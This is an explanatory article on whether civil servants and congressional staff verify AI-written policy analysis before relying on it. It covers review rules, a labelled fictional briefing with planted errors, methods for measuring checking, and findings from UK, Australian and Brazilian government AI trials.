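# Do officials check AI-generated policy analysis before they rely on it?

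## What officials are supposed to check, and the rules that assume they do

AI-generated policy analysis is any briefing, summary, evidence review, report or draft rule that a language model wrote, wholly or in part, for official use. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Civil servants in Britain and staff in the US Congress now use them in everyday work, generally under a human review rule, which requires a person to check or approve the output before anyone relies on it.

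The institutions warn their staff that AI models make mistakes, but usually reassure them that an official will catch those mistakes. The case for the safety of AI advice therefore depends on whether officials compare AI-written text with its sources before they use it. This is unsettled, and governments have seldom measured it.

### Where AI comes into policy work

Staff can use AI from the start of a policy paper, when they are looking for material. Assist, a tool for British government press and campaign staff, searches the government's website, analyses uploaded documents and drafts press releases, according to Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025). The AI Knowledge Hub, a British government website for public servants who use AI, offers prompts (ready-made instructions for a chatbot) for drafting briefings, summarising business cases and reviewing project documents against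 government rules. When ministers closed several in-house AI pilots, they kept Consult, a tool for analysing responses to public consultations, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. Congressional staff use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

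Nick Thomas-Symonds, a minister at the Cabinet Office (2026), told Parliament that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique their own drafts. He said that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text.

A paper passes through several people between first draft and decision. In a ministry, a policy official typically prompts the model and edits the output. A team leader reads the result, economists or lawyers may comment on their own parts, a senior official clears it, and the minister decides, often from the summary. A congressional office is smaller, and a draft may go from a junior aide to the chief of staff to the member in an afternoon. Unless someone tells them, the people after the first see only a tidy document from a colleague and don't know which sentences came from the model.

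That first person's job has also changed. A civil servant writing in Civil Service World asked a model for a ministerial submission (the standard paper that puts a decision to a minister) on a fictional policy area, and found that the work had gone from "write first, then read" to "read first, then improve". An official who starts from a finished draft may never have opened the sources they would have had to use to write the paper themselves.

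### Five kinds of error

Language models sometimes present false content as fact, which is called hallucination. The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025), a guide for departments, explains that designers typically build such systems to produce "statistically likely language patterns rather than reliable accounts of reality". A made-up reference can therefore look exactly like a real one. Checkers also have to watch for other problems, as the short example below shows. The paragraph, the places in it and the facts behind it are all made up.

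> **This briefing paragraph is made up.** Absence at Northmere's colleges is rising. Harker and Lyle (2023) found that free bus passes cut student absence by a fifth. The county's 2024 travel survey shows that fares are the main reason students miss class. Passes for the county's 12,400 college students, at £310 each, would cost £3.8 million a year. Seven in ten students already come by bus, so free passes would reduce absence across the county.

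The paragraph reads well, and its multiplication is right. But suppose it has five faults. Harker and Lyle never wrote the study attributed to them. The travel survey is real, but it asked students how they travel, not why they miss class. The enrolment register lists 14,200 students, but the paragraph transposes two of the digits, so the true cost is £4.4 million. The paragraph also omits that the neighbouring county of Westholm gave out free passes for two years and saw no change in absence. And if most students already come by bus, free passes would mostly pay for journeys they make anyway, so its last sentence gives no reason to expect less absence.

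| Error | Check that would catch it | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation: a reference to a study, case, law or quotation that does not exist (Harker and Lyle) | Look up the reference in a catalogue, journal or legal database | How to search; little about the subject |
| Unsupported citation: a reference to a real source that does not say what the text claims (the travel survey) | Open the source and find the passage | Enough of the subject to understand the source |
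| Wrong figure (12,400 students) | Trace the number to the original data and redo the calculation | Which dataset is the right one, with its year, units and definitions |
| Missing fact or study (Westholm) | Search afresh without the draft, or ask a specialist | What a full account of the subject would contain |
| Conclusion that does not follow (the last sentence) | Write out the steps from evidence to conclusion and test each one | How the policy is meant to work, and what the evidence can show |

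Verification means comparing a text's claims with sources or data outside it. Proofreading and editing for tone do not count. A proofreader could improve every sentence in the Northmere paragraph and still leave the wrong student count in place, because the number is consistent with the rest of the paragraph.

Some of these checks take much more work than others. Looking up Harker and Lyle takes a few minutes and needs no training in transport policy. Invented sources are also the failures that embarrass governments, as when South Africa withdrew a policy because of them. Finding Westholm is much harder because nothing in the paragraph points to it, and a checker who confirmed every statement would still miss it. Catching the faulty conclusion takes judgement as well as verification, because the argument can fail even when the seven-in-ten figure matches its source. A reference list with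 only real entries is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is sound.

Officials made most of these mistakes long before chatbots. The exception is invented citations, which an honest official working from real papers would rarely produce.

### The wording of the rules

The Department for Business and Trade (2026) has one of the firmest published British rules: "human review/approval of AI tool output is mandatory". The minister Kate Dearden quoted this policy on 21 April 2026, replying to a member of Parliament who had asked whether the department used AI to help draft legislation and policy. She said staff use AI for initial drafts, summaries and research. The policy also makes individuals accountable for "the accuracy of work where AI tools have been used".

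It is harder to say which guidance binds the civil service as a whole. In a written answer on 20 March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" the AI Playbook (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thomas-Symonds repeated this in May. But on 9 June, Ian Murray told Parliament that the Playbook governs the use of generative AI across government, in reply to a question to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2026). The AI Knowledge Hub's *How-tos and resources* page supports a third reading, that the new material complements and updates the Playbook. The Hub's page on AI governance is still marked as a draft taken from the Playbook. On the *About* page, the Hub's editors describe the site as "not a comprehensive source of AI policy".

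The confusion matters less to a checker than it might, because both texts ask for much the same thing. The principles on the AI Knowledge Hub include "AI outputs are not always accurate, you must verify them" and "Humans must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The UK Government's Playbook tells the end user to "check that outputs are accurate", and its summary in the *AI Playbook Posters* specifies that "a trained and qualified person" should review them.

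Two other British instructions come closer to describing an actual check. Murray set out the Hub's guidance on ministerial submissions in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ministers* (2026), an answer of 8 June. He said officials have to read the AI's draft for accuracy and must also check "that all sources are verified". Government Communications tells users of Assist: "Always fact-check outputs against official sources." This instruction is unusual because it tells users to compare the text with something outside it.

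In the US House of Representatives, the Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the chamber's internal operations, set out five "guardrails" that spring. Under the one on human oversight, decisions, "particularly those with significant impact, must ultimately rest with human experts", who should understand the limitations and biases of AI output. That September the committee and the House's chief administrative officer announced a full policy in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The policy sets out permitted and prohibited uses, and the House is to review it at least once a year, according to the committee's closing report that December (Committee on House Administration, 2024).

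The House and Senate do not publish their AI policies, FedScoop reported, so outsiders know the current House rules mainly through journalists who obtained them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that House staff may not put constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. The ban on finalizing legislation comes closest to requiring human review, but it does not cover briefings or research memos. The House seldom enforces any of these rules. Staff may also be unfamiliar with them. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told House appropriators that trainees describe themselves as "unsure of what is permitted".

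Individual offices decide much for themselves, and they can adapt a model policy, *Generative AI Use Policy*. It recommends AI for background research and for summarising public documents. Staff should always "fact-check outputs", because the tools can produce wrong citations and "completely falsified information". The policy makes individuals "responsible for the content they produce, use, and sign-off on".

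Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to disregard or override its output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, which no other rule described here mentions. The high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It does not include writing a briefing for a minister, so Article 14 provides no checking procedure for an official in Brussels who asks a chatbot for an evidence review. The duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*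 (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

### What the rules leave open

Even if the Northmere paragraph came from a department with a mandatory review rule, it could be unclear who had to look up Harker and Lyle. Under the wording at the Department for Business and Trade, either the official who prompted the model or the team leader who cleared the paper could do it, and each might reasonably suppose that the other had. The Playbook does not settle this, because it gives end users the duty to check but places ultimate responsibility for any output with the public organisation. The phrase "trained and qualified" helps only if someone specifies the subject. An official who has taken a course on chatbots can find out that a study does not exist, but probably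 won't notice that Westholm is missing.

The wording is also vague about what counts as a check. "Review/approval" could be read to mean that approval alone is enough, and a manager can approve a paper without comparing any statement with its source. In his answer, Murray asks officials to read the draft for accuracy, but careful reading would expose only the last of Northmere's errors. His second requirement, on sources, would catch the invented study. It would catch the misused survey only if "verified" means that a source supports the claim, not just that it exists.

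The "Verified" label on some prompts in the Hub's library, including one for drafting a briefing for senior stakeholders, can mislead. The APS Academy's *UK Government Knowledge Hub prompt library* page explains to Australian public servants that the label means professionals in the subject have approved the prompt. Those public servants must still check whatever the prompt produces.

These texts mostly don't specify how thorough the check should be. Checking an evidence review with 80 references would take more than 13 hours at ten minutes a reference, and an official can't tell from any of the texts whether the department expects a full check, a sample, or a glance at the reference list. There is a fair defence of this, since a two-line summary needs less checking than a national strategy and it would be a bad rule that fixed one procedure for both. The Playbook asks departments to scale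 their controls to risk, but someone in each department still has to decide how much checking each level of risk requires and write that down.

Stricter checks exist. In independent referencing, someone who did not write the text checks every factual statement against its source. A spot check is an unannounced check of a sample of finished work. None of the published wording quoted above requires either for a policy paper.

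The rules are weakest on record-keeping. An office could ask for disclosure, a statement in the document that AI was used and for what, or for certification, a signed statement by a named person that the content has been checked. The Committee on House Administration disclosed in its own report on the guardrails that people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool helped with clarity and concision midway, and later "reviews and approvals were human". Most documents disclose less, but a reader still can't tell whether anyone compared the report with its sources. The *Generative AI Use Policy* template ends with a signature line, but staff sign only to confirm that they have read the policy and will comply with it. They sign once, and later documents carry no record of a check. The Playbook asks for documentation at every stage of an AI system's life, from data collection to retirement, but those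 records cover the tool and wouldn't show what happened to a particular briefing.

Without such records, a government has little evidence to offer when asked how it knows the work is accurate. When asked this in March, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cited training that had reached over 221,000 civil servants and, on accuracy, large-scale pilots that produce evidence on "AI performance". Evidence of how well the tool performs doesn't show the share of drafts whose sources an official opened. The UK Government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* tells departments to monitor whether their safeguards work, which in principle includes human review. A department could start by planting ten known errors in a draft and counting how many of them reviewers correct. This would measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, a figure that none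 of these rules now produces.

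## How to find out whether checking happened

Besides planting errors, an office can find out whether staff check AI drafts by asking them, having them keep diaries, watching them do a task, reading software logs, re-checking finished documents or counting failures that become public. These methods measure different things, so an office can look careful by one method but not by another.

| Method | What it measures | How it misleads |
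|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | What people remember and are willing to report | "Checking" may mean a quick read-through |
| Diaries | What people write down soon after each task | Keeping the diary reminds people to check, and busy days go missing |
| Observed tasks | What people do in front of an observer | Being watched encourages care, while a practice task with nothing at stake discourages it |
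| Software logs | Links opened, time before approval, share of output changed or rejected | People may open a link without reading it, or check outside the software |
| Planted errors | Share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Re-checking finished documents | Errors that survived review | A clean document may have started as a clean draft |
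| Counting public failures | Errors that outsiders found and publicised | Nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI |

The best recent evidence on checking behaviour comes from studies of web users, students, researchers and programmers. It is useful for judging the methods, but it can't be used to estimate how often officials in any ministry check AI-generated analysis.

### Asking staff

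Surveys cost little to run, and respondents describe themselves as fairly careful. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would miss a plausible invented citation. Some respondents described looking over grammar and tone, which doesn't verify that the content is correct.

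People report less checking when the question is narrower. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a survey about a human resources tool, 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in its AI answers. An office that wants a useful answer should ask officials about one recent document, for instance how many references they opened in the last AI-drafted paper they cleared.

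The reply "I noticed no errors" is the hardest to interpret. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a Brazilian internal control office where the responsible official reviewed every AI-assisted document and the head of the unit then validated it. According to the institutional report, nobody reported any AI-related problems in the period. The drafts may have been sound, or the reviewers may never have opened a source.

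An office that reports no errors may not have checked for them. Suppose two offices each clear 50 AI drafts. One traces every reference, and all its drafts are accurate. The other reads its drafts only for tone and misses invented citations in 20 of them. Both can truthfully report that they noticed no errors. If the second office starts to check properly, it will report more errors, and a manager who treats those reports as bad news will give staff a reason to stop looking.

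Diaries depend less on memory because people write them soon after the task. The Department for Business and Trade used one in its trial of an AI assistant. But the official still decides what counts as a check, and "checked the figures" could mean anything from recalculating them to glancing at them. A better diary form would have officials record which source they opened and what they changed as a result.

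### Watching people and reading logs

An observer can record whether people open an AI system's references instead of relying on their own accounts. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions and judge the accuracy of the answers. Using the references was optional. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet the students gave most systems satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, and someone can read a reference's title without clicking on it. Still, these students were explicitly asked to judge accuracy, and they mostly did so without opening the references.

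Logs cover far more people, in their ordinary work or browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page showed an AI summary, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. The researchers counted only the first three links and collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, and some of those clicks may have been checks.

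This 1% is a share of visits and the survey's 75% is a share of people, so the gap between them doesn't show that people lie. Someone who opens a source for one answer in a hundred can honestly say they check sometimes, and most searches don't matter enough to check. Neither figure is a good estimate of what an official does when clearing a ministerial submission, because that official has much more reason to look.

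An average can also hide the difference between people who always check and people who never do. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with six questions, 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system on every question and 63 did so on none. An office divided like this might report that staff check about half the time, even though almost no one there checks at that rate. It would need to find the people who never check, and reminders to all staff probably wouldn't do much.

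How often people open sources also depends on how the software displays them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of displaying citations to people writing essays with AI. Participants hovered over citation cards an average of 33 times when the cards were in a sidebar and 26 times when they were in a footer, significantly more than with the other two layouts. The number of citations was nearly the same in all four. If staff open more sources after a software update, the new layout may be the reason, rather than greater care.

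A log of clicks doesn't show why someone clicked. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from Asta, a tool that finds and summarises scientific papers. The public version of their data has 258,935 queries. They treat a click through to a paper as a sign of satisfaction, because people who click tend to come back. But the user could also be checking a claim or collecting papers to read later. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants followed a chatbot's links or searched the web, and also asked them which sources they had used. An office could combine logs and questions in the same way.

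Time before approval is a more promising measure, though a crude one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers work with an AI coding assistant that sometimes made hidden mistakes. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the mistake (62% against 43%), so keystrokes would have been a misleading sign of diligence.

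Managers can also monitor how often staff change or reject what the model writes. A low rejection rate could mean that the tool is good or that staff approve everything, and a high rate of changes could mostly be edits for tone. Logs are stronger evidence that a check did not happen than that it did. If an official approves an evidence review with 80 references after three minutes without opening any of them, the references went unchecked unless someone checked them elsewhere.

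### Planted errors

This experiment shows that different measures of checking can give very different results for the same people. Each programmer had two tasks in which the assistant's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests. Of the 71 such tasks with a usable result, the programmers fixed the defect in 28, or 39%. In 65 of the 71, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so a measure of activity would have put checking at 92%. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

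Much of the gap came from checks that could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, the code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The programmers' targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues could establish this because they knew where each mistake was.

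An office can do the same with a briefing. Suppose it plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 13. The catch rate is 13/20, or 65%, but 20 is a small number and the reviewers might have done better or worse with a different 20. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express that uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.65), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. This gives 43% to 82%. The office can conclude that its reviewers miss a good deal, but it can't tell whether they catch most errors or fewer than half. With 80 planted errors and 52 caught, the range would narrow to between 54% and 75%.

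The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found six unplanted errors and they catch 65% of all errors, the draft originally had about nine (6/0.65), so about three remain. At the ends of the catch rate's range, the original total would be about 7 or 14.

Both calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. This matters because success in the programming experiment ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A test made up entirely of invented citations would overstate how well an office checks if its reviewers look up references but never notice a missing study. Mixing the types of error helps, but with only four of each, catching two would give an estimated catch rate of 15% to 85% for that type. The formula also assumes that each catch is independent of the others. A reviewer who skips the reference list will miss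 every invented citation in it, so the range should be wider than the one the formula gives.

Reviewers who know about the test will probably behave differently. The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. One said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI judgment in science. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known change, and compares responses to a neutral request with responses to an explicit instruction to audit. An office could adapt this by giving half its reviewers the altered draft "for clearance" and telling the other half to look for errors in it. If the second group caught far more, the reviewers would be able to find errors but not in the habit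 of looking for them. Whoever runs the test must keep the verified copy and make sure the altered draft never reaches a minister.

### Re-checking finished documents

A reviewer can instead take a random sample of finished documents and trace their claims to the sources. This is the most direct measure of whether the work is fit to rely on, but it is weaker evidence of checking, because a document with no errors may have had none in its first draft. Keeping the model's first draft for comparison makes the review much more informative. If the first draft of the Northmere paragraph had five faults and the only one left in the final version was the omission of the Westholm study, someone removed the other four, though they may have cut a sentence for length without knowing it was wrong.

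The re-checker will miss things too. Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many. Suppose Asha finds 12 errors in a report, Ben finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Ben found six of Asha's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 10 are half the total, the report contains about 20. In general, with a and b errors found and c in common, the estimated total is

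ab/c = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

Asha and Ben have found 16 different errors between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain.

This works only if Ben's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether Asha found it. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find. A report might have 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer would find 20 errors, with about 16 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 24 instead of 40. Missing evidence is the sort of hard error that both reviewers overlook, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

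Comparing notes also lowers the estimate, because it increases the overlap. The estimate rises if the reviewers divide the report between them, because each then finds errors the other had no chance to see, or if they count correct statements as errors. When the overlap is small, one shared error more or less changes the estimate considerably. With five shared errors instead of six the estimate is 24, with seven it is 17, and with none the formula gives no answer.

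### Public failures and the missing denominator

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of court cases in which people relied on false AI-generated material. It had passed 1,200 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Each case is good evidence that a check failed or never took place. The tally can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The failure rate would be 1.2% if there were 100,000 such filings, but only about 0.012% if there were ten million. Both figures would also leave out false citations that nobody caught.

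The same number is missing for government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". But each use could involve one document or thousands, so dividing the number of embarrassing reports by 3,611 would give a meaningless rate.

Public failures are also an unrepresentative sample. In court, an opponent has good reason to look up citations, but a confidential briefing has no opponent, so its false references may never be discovered. A rising count of public failures could therefore mean that people use AI more, that they check less, or that outsiders have become better at spotting the errors.

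### Whether AI caused the error

Counting AI failures also requires knowing that AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that rested on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the cases came from.

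Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker, a public database of AI failures, listed the case anyway, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The entry quoted the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of a false citation.

A denial doesn't settle whether someone used AI either. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in March 2026, the husband's lawyer denied using AI and said he had filed the wrong draft because of a cracked laptop screen. The court said its analysis would be the same whether or not he had used AI. According to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026), the local station WOWT reported in April that the lawyer had admitted in an affidavit to using it. In a New Mexico murder appeal, the lawyer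 attributed the invented police testimony and witnesses in his brief to ChatGPT, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. An admission is stronger evidence of AI use than the look of a false citation, though people who didn't read their own brief can also blame a chatbot because it's convenient.

*State v. Smith* therefore counts as a failure of verification, since the lawyer admitted that her checking fell short, but not as an error known to come from AI. If an office keeps the prompts, the model's output and the document's version history, a reviewer can see whether a false reference was already in the model's text or was added later.

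## Civil service trials: what staff reported about checking

Governments trialled AI assistants with tens of thousands of staff in 2024 and 2025, and collected far more evidence on time saved and satisfaction than on checking. Most of the trials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Staff often told interviewers that they reviewed what it wrote, but none of these trials published a figure for how often officials compared AI-generated policy analysis with its sources.

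### The trial that asked staff directly

The UK Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task they used Copilot for. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 tasks. Staff used Copilot to draft a report or briefing in only 114 of these tasks and to summarise research in 45. Meeting notes and emails were much more common.

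The Department for Business and Trade's diary form included the question "Did you quality assure (QA) Copilot Pro's output?" for each task. This is question 26 in an annex to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), but the department did not publish the answers.

It did publish answers to the next question, about how long staff spent on quality assurance compared with doing the task without Copilot. But the chart combines people who did no quality assurance with people who said the comparison didn't apply. This combined share was 36% for scheduling and 15% for data analysis. Those were the highest shares apart from image generation, so the share for drafting reports can't have been above 15%.

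On a generous reading, staff did some quality assurance on most of the reports they drafted with Copilot. However, some diarists left the question about this blank, and much of the quality assurance may have been proofreading. When the department asked what they had changed in Copilot's output, many said they had corrected grammar, American spellings and tone, and several said they had corrected inaccurate information.

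Respondents also said they spent less time than usual on quality assurance for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting notes. Copilot's text may have contained fewer mistakes, or looked clean enough that people stopped looking for them. The department reported that quality assurance was inconsistent across people and tasks.

In the diary, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% said they had not, 11% were unsure and 22% gave no answer. About a third of those who answered yes or no had therefore noticed some. Some of the 43% may have missed false information, and others may have used Copilot for tasks where it was unlikely to produce any. For example, interviewees who used it only to improve the tone of their own emails reported no hallucinations.

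The department interviewed 13 users. They generally said they checked output before using it, but some acknowledged that they might not review it thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. Skipping a thorough review is sensible for a private to-do list but riskier in policy work, because an official can write a briefing from an AI summary and pass on its errors without sharing the summary itself.

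The Department for Business and Trade also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. Some analysed a fictional dataset and presented the results on a slide. Others compared two reports and emailed a summary to senior staff. A researcher then marked each output for accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
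|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making a slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |

Each average covers at most three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these gaps. Still, the Copilot users handed in inaccurate analysis and slides even though a researcher was watching and they had the original data, so whatever checking they did was not enough. The department did not publish how many people opened the source reports or recalculated a figure, though it could have counted them, because participants shared their screens and researchers recorded every session.

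### Larger trials that left checking out

The Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for British departments, organised a trial with 20,000 staff from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations took part, including the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions. The British trials therefore overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent trials would be.

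The main survey in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) drew 7,115 responses. The listed topics were familiarity with AI, how much people used Copilot, how effective it was, how much time it saved and how they would feel about losing it, and did not include checking. Some respondents commented that they had concerns about accuracy, and a finance official in a focus group complained that Copilot often relied on external data "without built-in verification".

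Some participants also tried Copilot agents, which are versions of the assistant set up for a particular job. When an agent drew on a folder of documents, it did not reliably identify which ones it had used for an answer. An official who wanted to verify a sentence would then have to search the folder for its source.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that Copilot users "consistently reviewed and edited its outputs before using them". The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, with 3,549 licences for head-office staff. The department received 1,716 survey responses from licence holders and 2,535 from a comparison group without licences. It also interviewed 19 users for about an hour each.

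This is the most reassuring statement about checking in any of the British trials, but it is based on the 19 interviews. The evaluators reported no survey result on checking, and they described the interview findings as "illustrative rather than representative". The interviewees also differed. One said they always cross-checked and never used Copilot's text as the final document. Another said of meeting notes, "I barely have to update the notes."

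In the survey, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Interviewees said their confidence often came from already knowing the material. Someone who attended a meeting can check the notes against their memory, if imperfectly. They can't do that with an evidence review on an unfamiliar subject. Interviewees said they scrutinised unfamiliar content more closely, but the evaluators did not measure whether they did, or whether they opened any sources.

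Enthusiasm may also have biased the answers. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and 77% of users said they were extremely interested in keeping theirs. The Department for Work and Pensions warned that a wish to keep Copilot could have inflated the reported time savings. The same wish could also have led people to overstate how careful they were.

Australia ran an earlier trial, from January to June 2024. Its Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 7,769 licences across almost 60 government bodies that had volunteered. The agency commissioned a consultancy, Nous, to evaluate the results through interviews, focus groups and three surveys, which drew 1,556, 1,159 and 831 responses.

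The Digital Transformation Agency reported that 61% of managers in the middle survey could not confidently identify Copilot's output. Staff were also unsure whether they had to disclose using it. A manager who doesn't know which drafts used AI can't give those drafts extra scrutiny.

The UK Department for Business and Trade has a standard disclaimer that staff must add to work done with AI. None of its interviewees mentioned this requirement, though some people in the observed sessions did add the disclaimer.

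### The Brazilian claim that every document was reviewed

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* makes a much stronger claim about two offices in Brazil's Federal District. One is the health department's internal control office, which, as noted earlier, reported no AI-related problems. The other is the economic development department's internal control unit, which examines contracts and public spending. There, according to the paper, every AI-assisted document in 2025 went through a "Triple Review" by its drafter, the drafter's supervisor and the official who signed it.

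The evidence for this is a written policy and the unit's signed annual report. The study includes no log of reviews, no count of corrections and no examples of errors that a supervisor caught. The author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, designed and taught the AI training and managed both offices during the period. He also signed the health office's report, while his superior signed the other office's. He discloses all of this, but nobody independent has confirmed that the reviews took place.

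The claim could be true. The unit produced 419 documents in 2025, so reviewing each three times would take 1,257 reviews, or about five per working day. A small team could manage that if most of the documents were routine orders. But 122 of them were technical reports, the most demanding kind, up from 66 the year before. That increase makes thorough review harder to sustain, and the average time to process a case also fell from 34 days to 17. Figures on how long supervisors spent on each report and how often they sent one back would help test the claim.

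The offices had detailed records of other things, such as the health office's average processing time, which the government's case system measured to the minute. An auditor could ask for the version history of 20 technical reports and look for changes by the supervisor and the signing official. If they really reviewed the reports, at least some should show substantive corrections.

### Trials in which someone arranged the checks

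The UK Home Office tested two AI tools in asylum casework between May and December 2024. One summarised asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The other searched the department's policy notes on applicants' home countries. These tools support decisions about individuals, but a caseworker with an AI summary faces much the same question as a policy official with an AI evidence review: whether to check it before relying on it.

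According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every interview summary for accuracy before caseworkers saw it, and removed the 9% they found to be inaccurate or missing information. This is the clearest example of verification in any of the trials. But because the faulty summaries were removed first, the pilot can't show whether caseworkers would have caught the faults themselves. The Home Office could have tested this by giving caseworkers some of those summaries in a practice exercise.

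The summaries would have been hard for caseworkers to check because they did not indicate where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple. To verify a summary, a caseworker would have had to search or reread the transcript, which is the work the tool was meant to reduce. Some interviewees said they saved little time for this reason.

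Even after the specialists' check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is about six people, since the Home Office used only the 26 survey responses from the pilot's first phase. Byline Times (2025) cited a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. If that is right, either the specialists missed some errors or the caseworkers counted more things as errors.

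The Home Office also reviewed a sample of asylum decisions and found that a similar proportion passed its quality assessment with and without the tools. This is reassuring about the pilot, but specialists screened the summaries, so it is weaker evidence about a service without that screening. The department also interviewed caseworkers to look into over-reliance. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

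In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that the tool was designed with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim. That restriction doesn't establish that anyone will compare a summary with the transcript. Another Home Office answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, confirmed the specialists' role in the pilot and said the summary tool was not yet in operational use.

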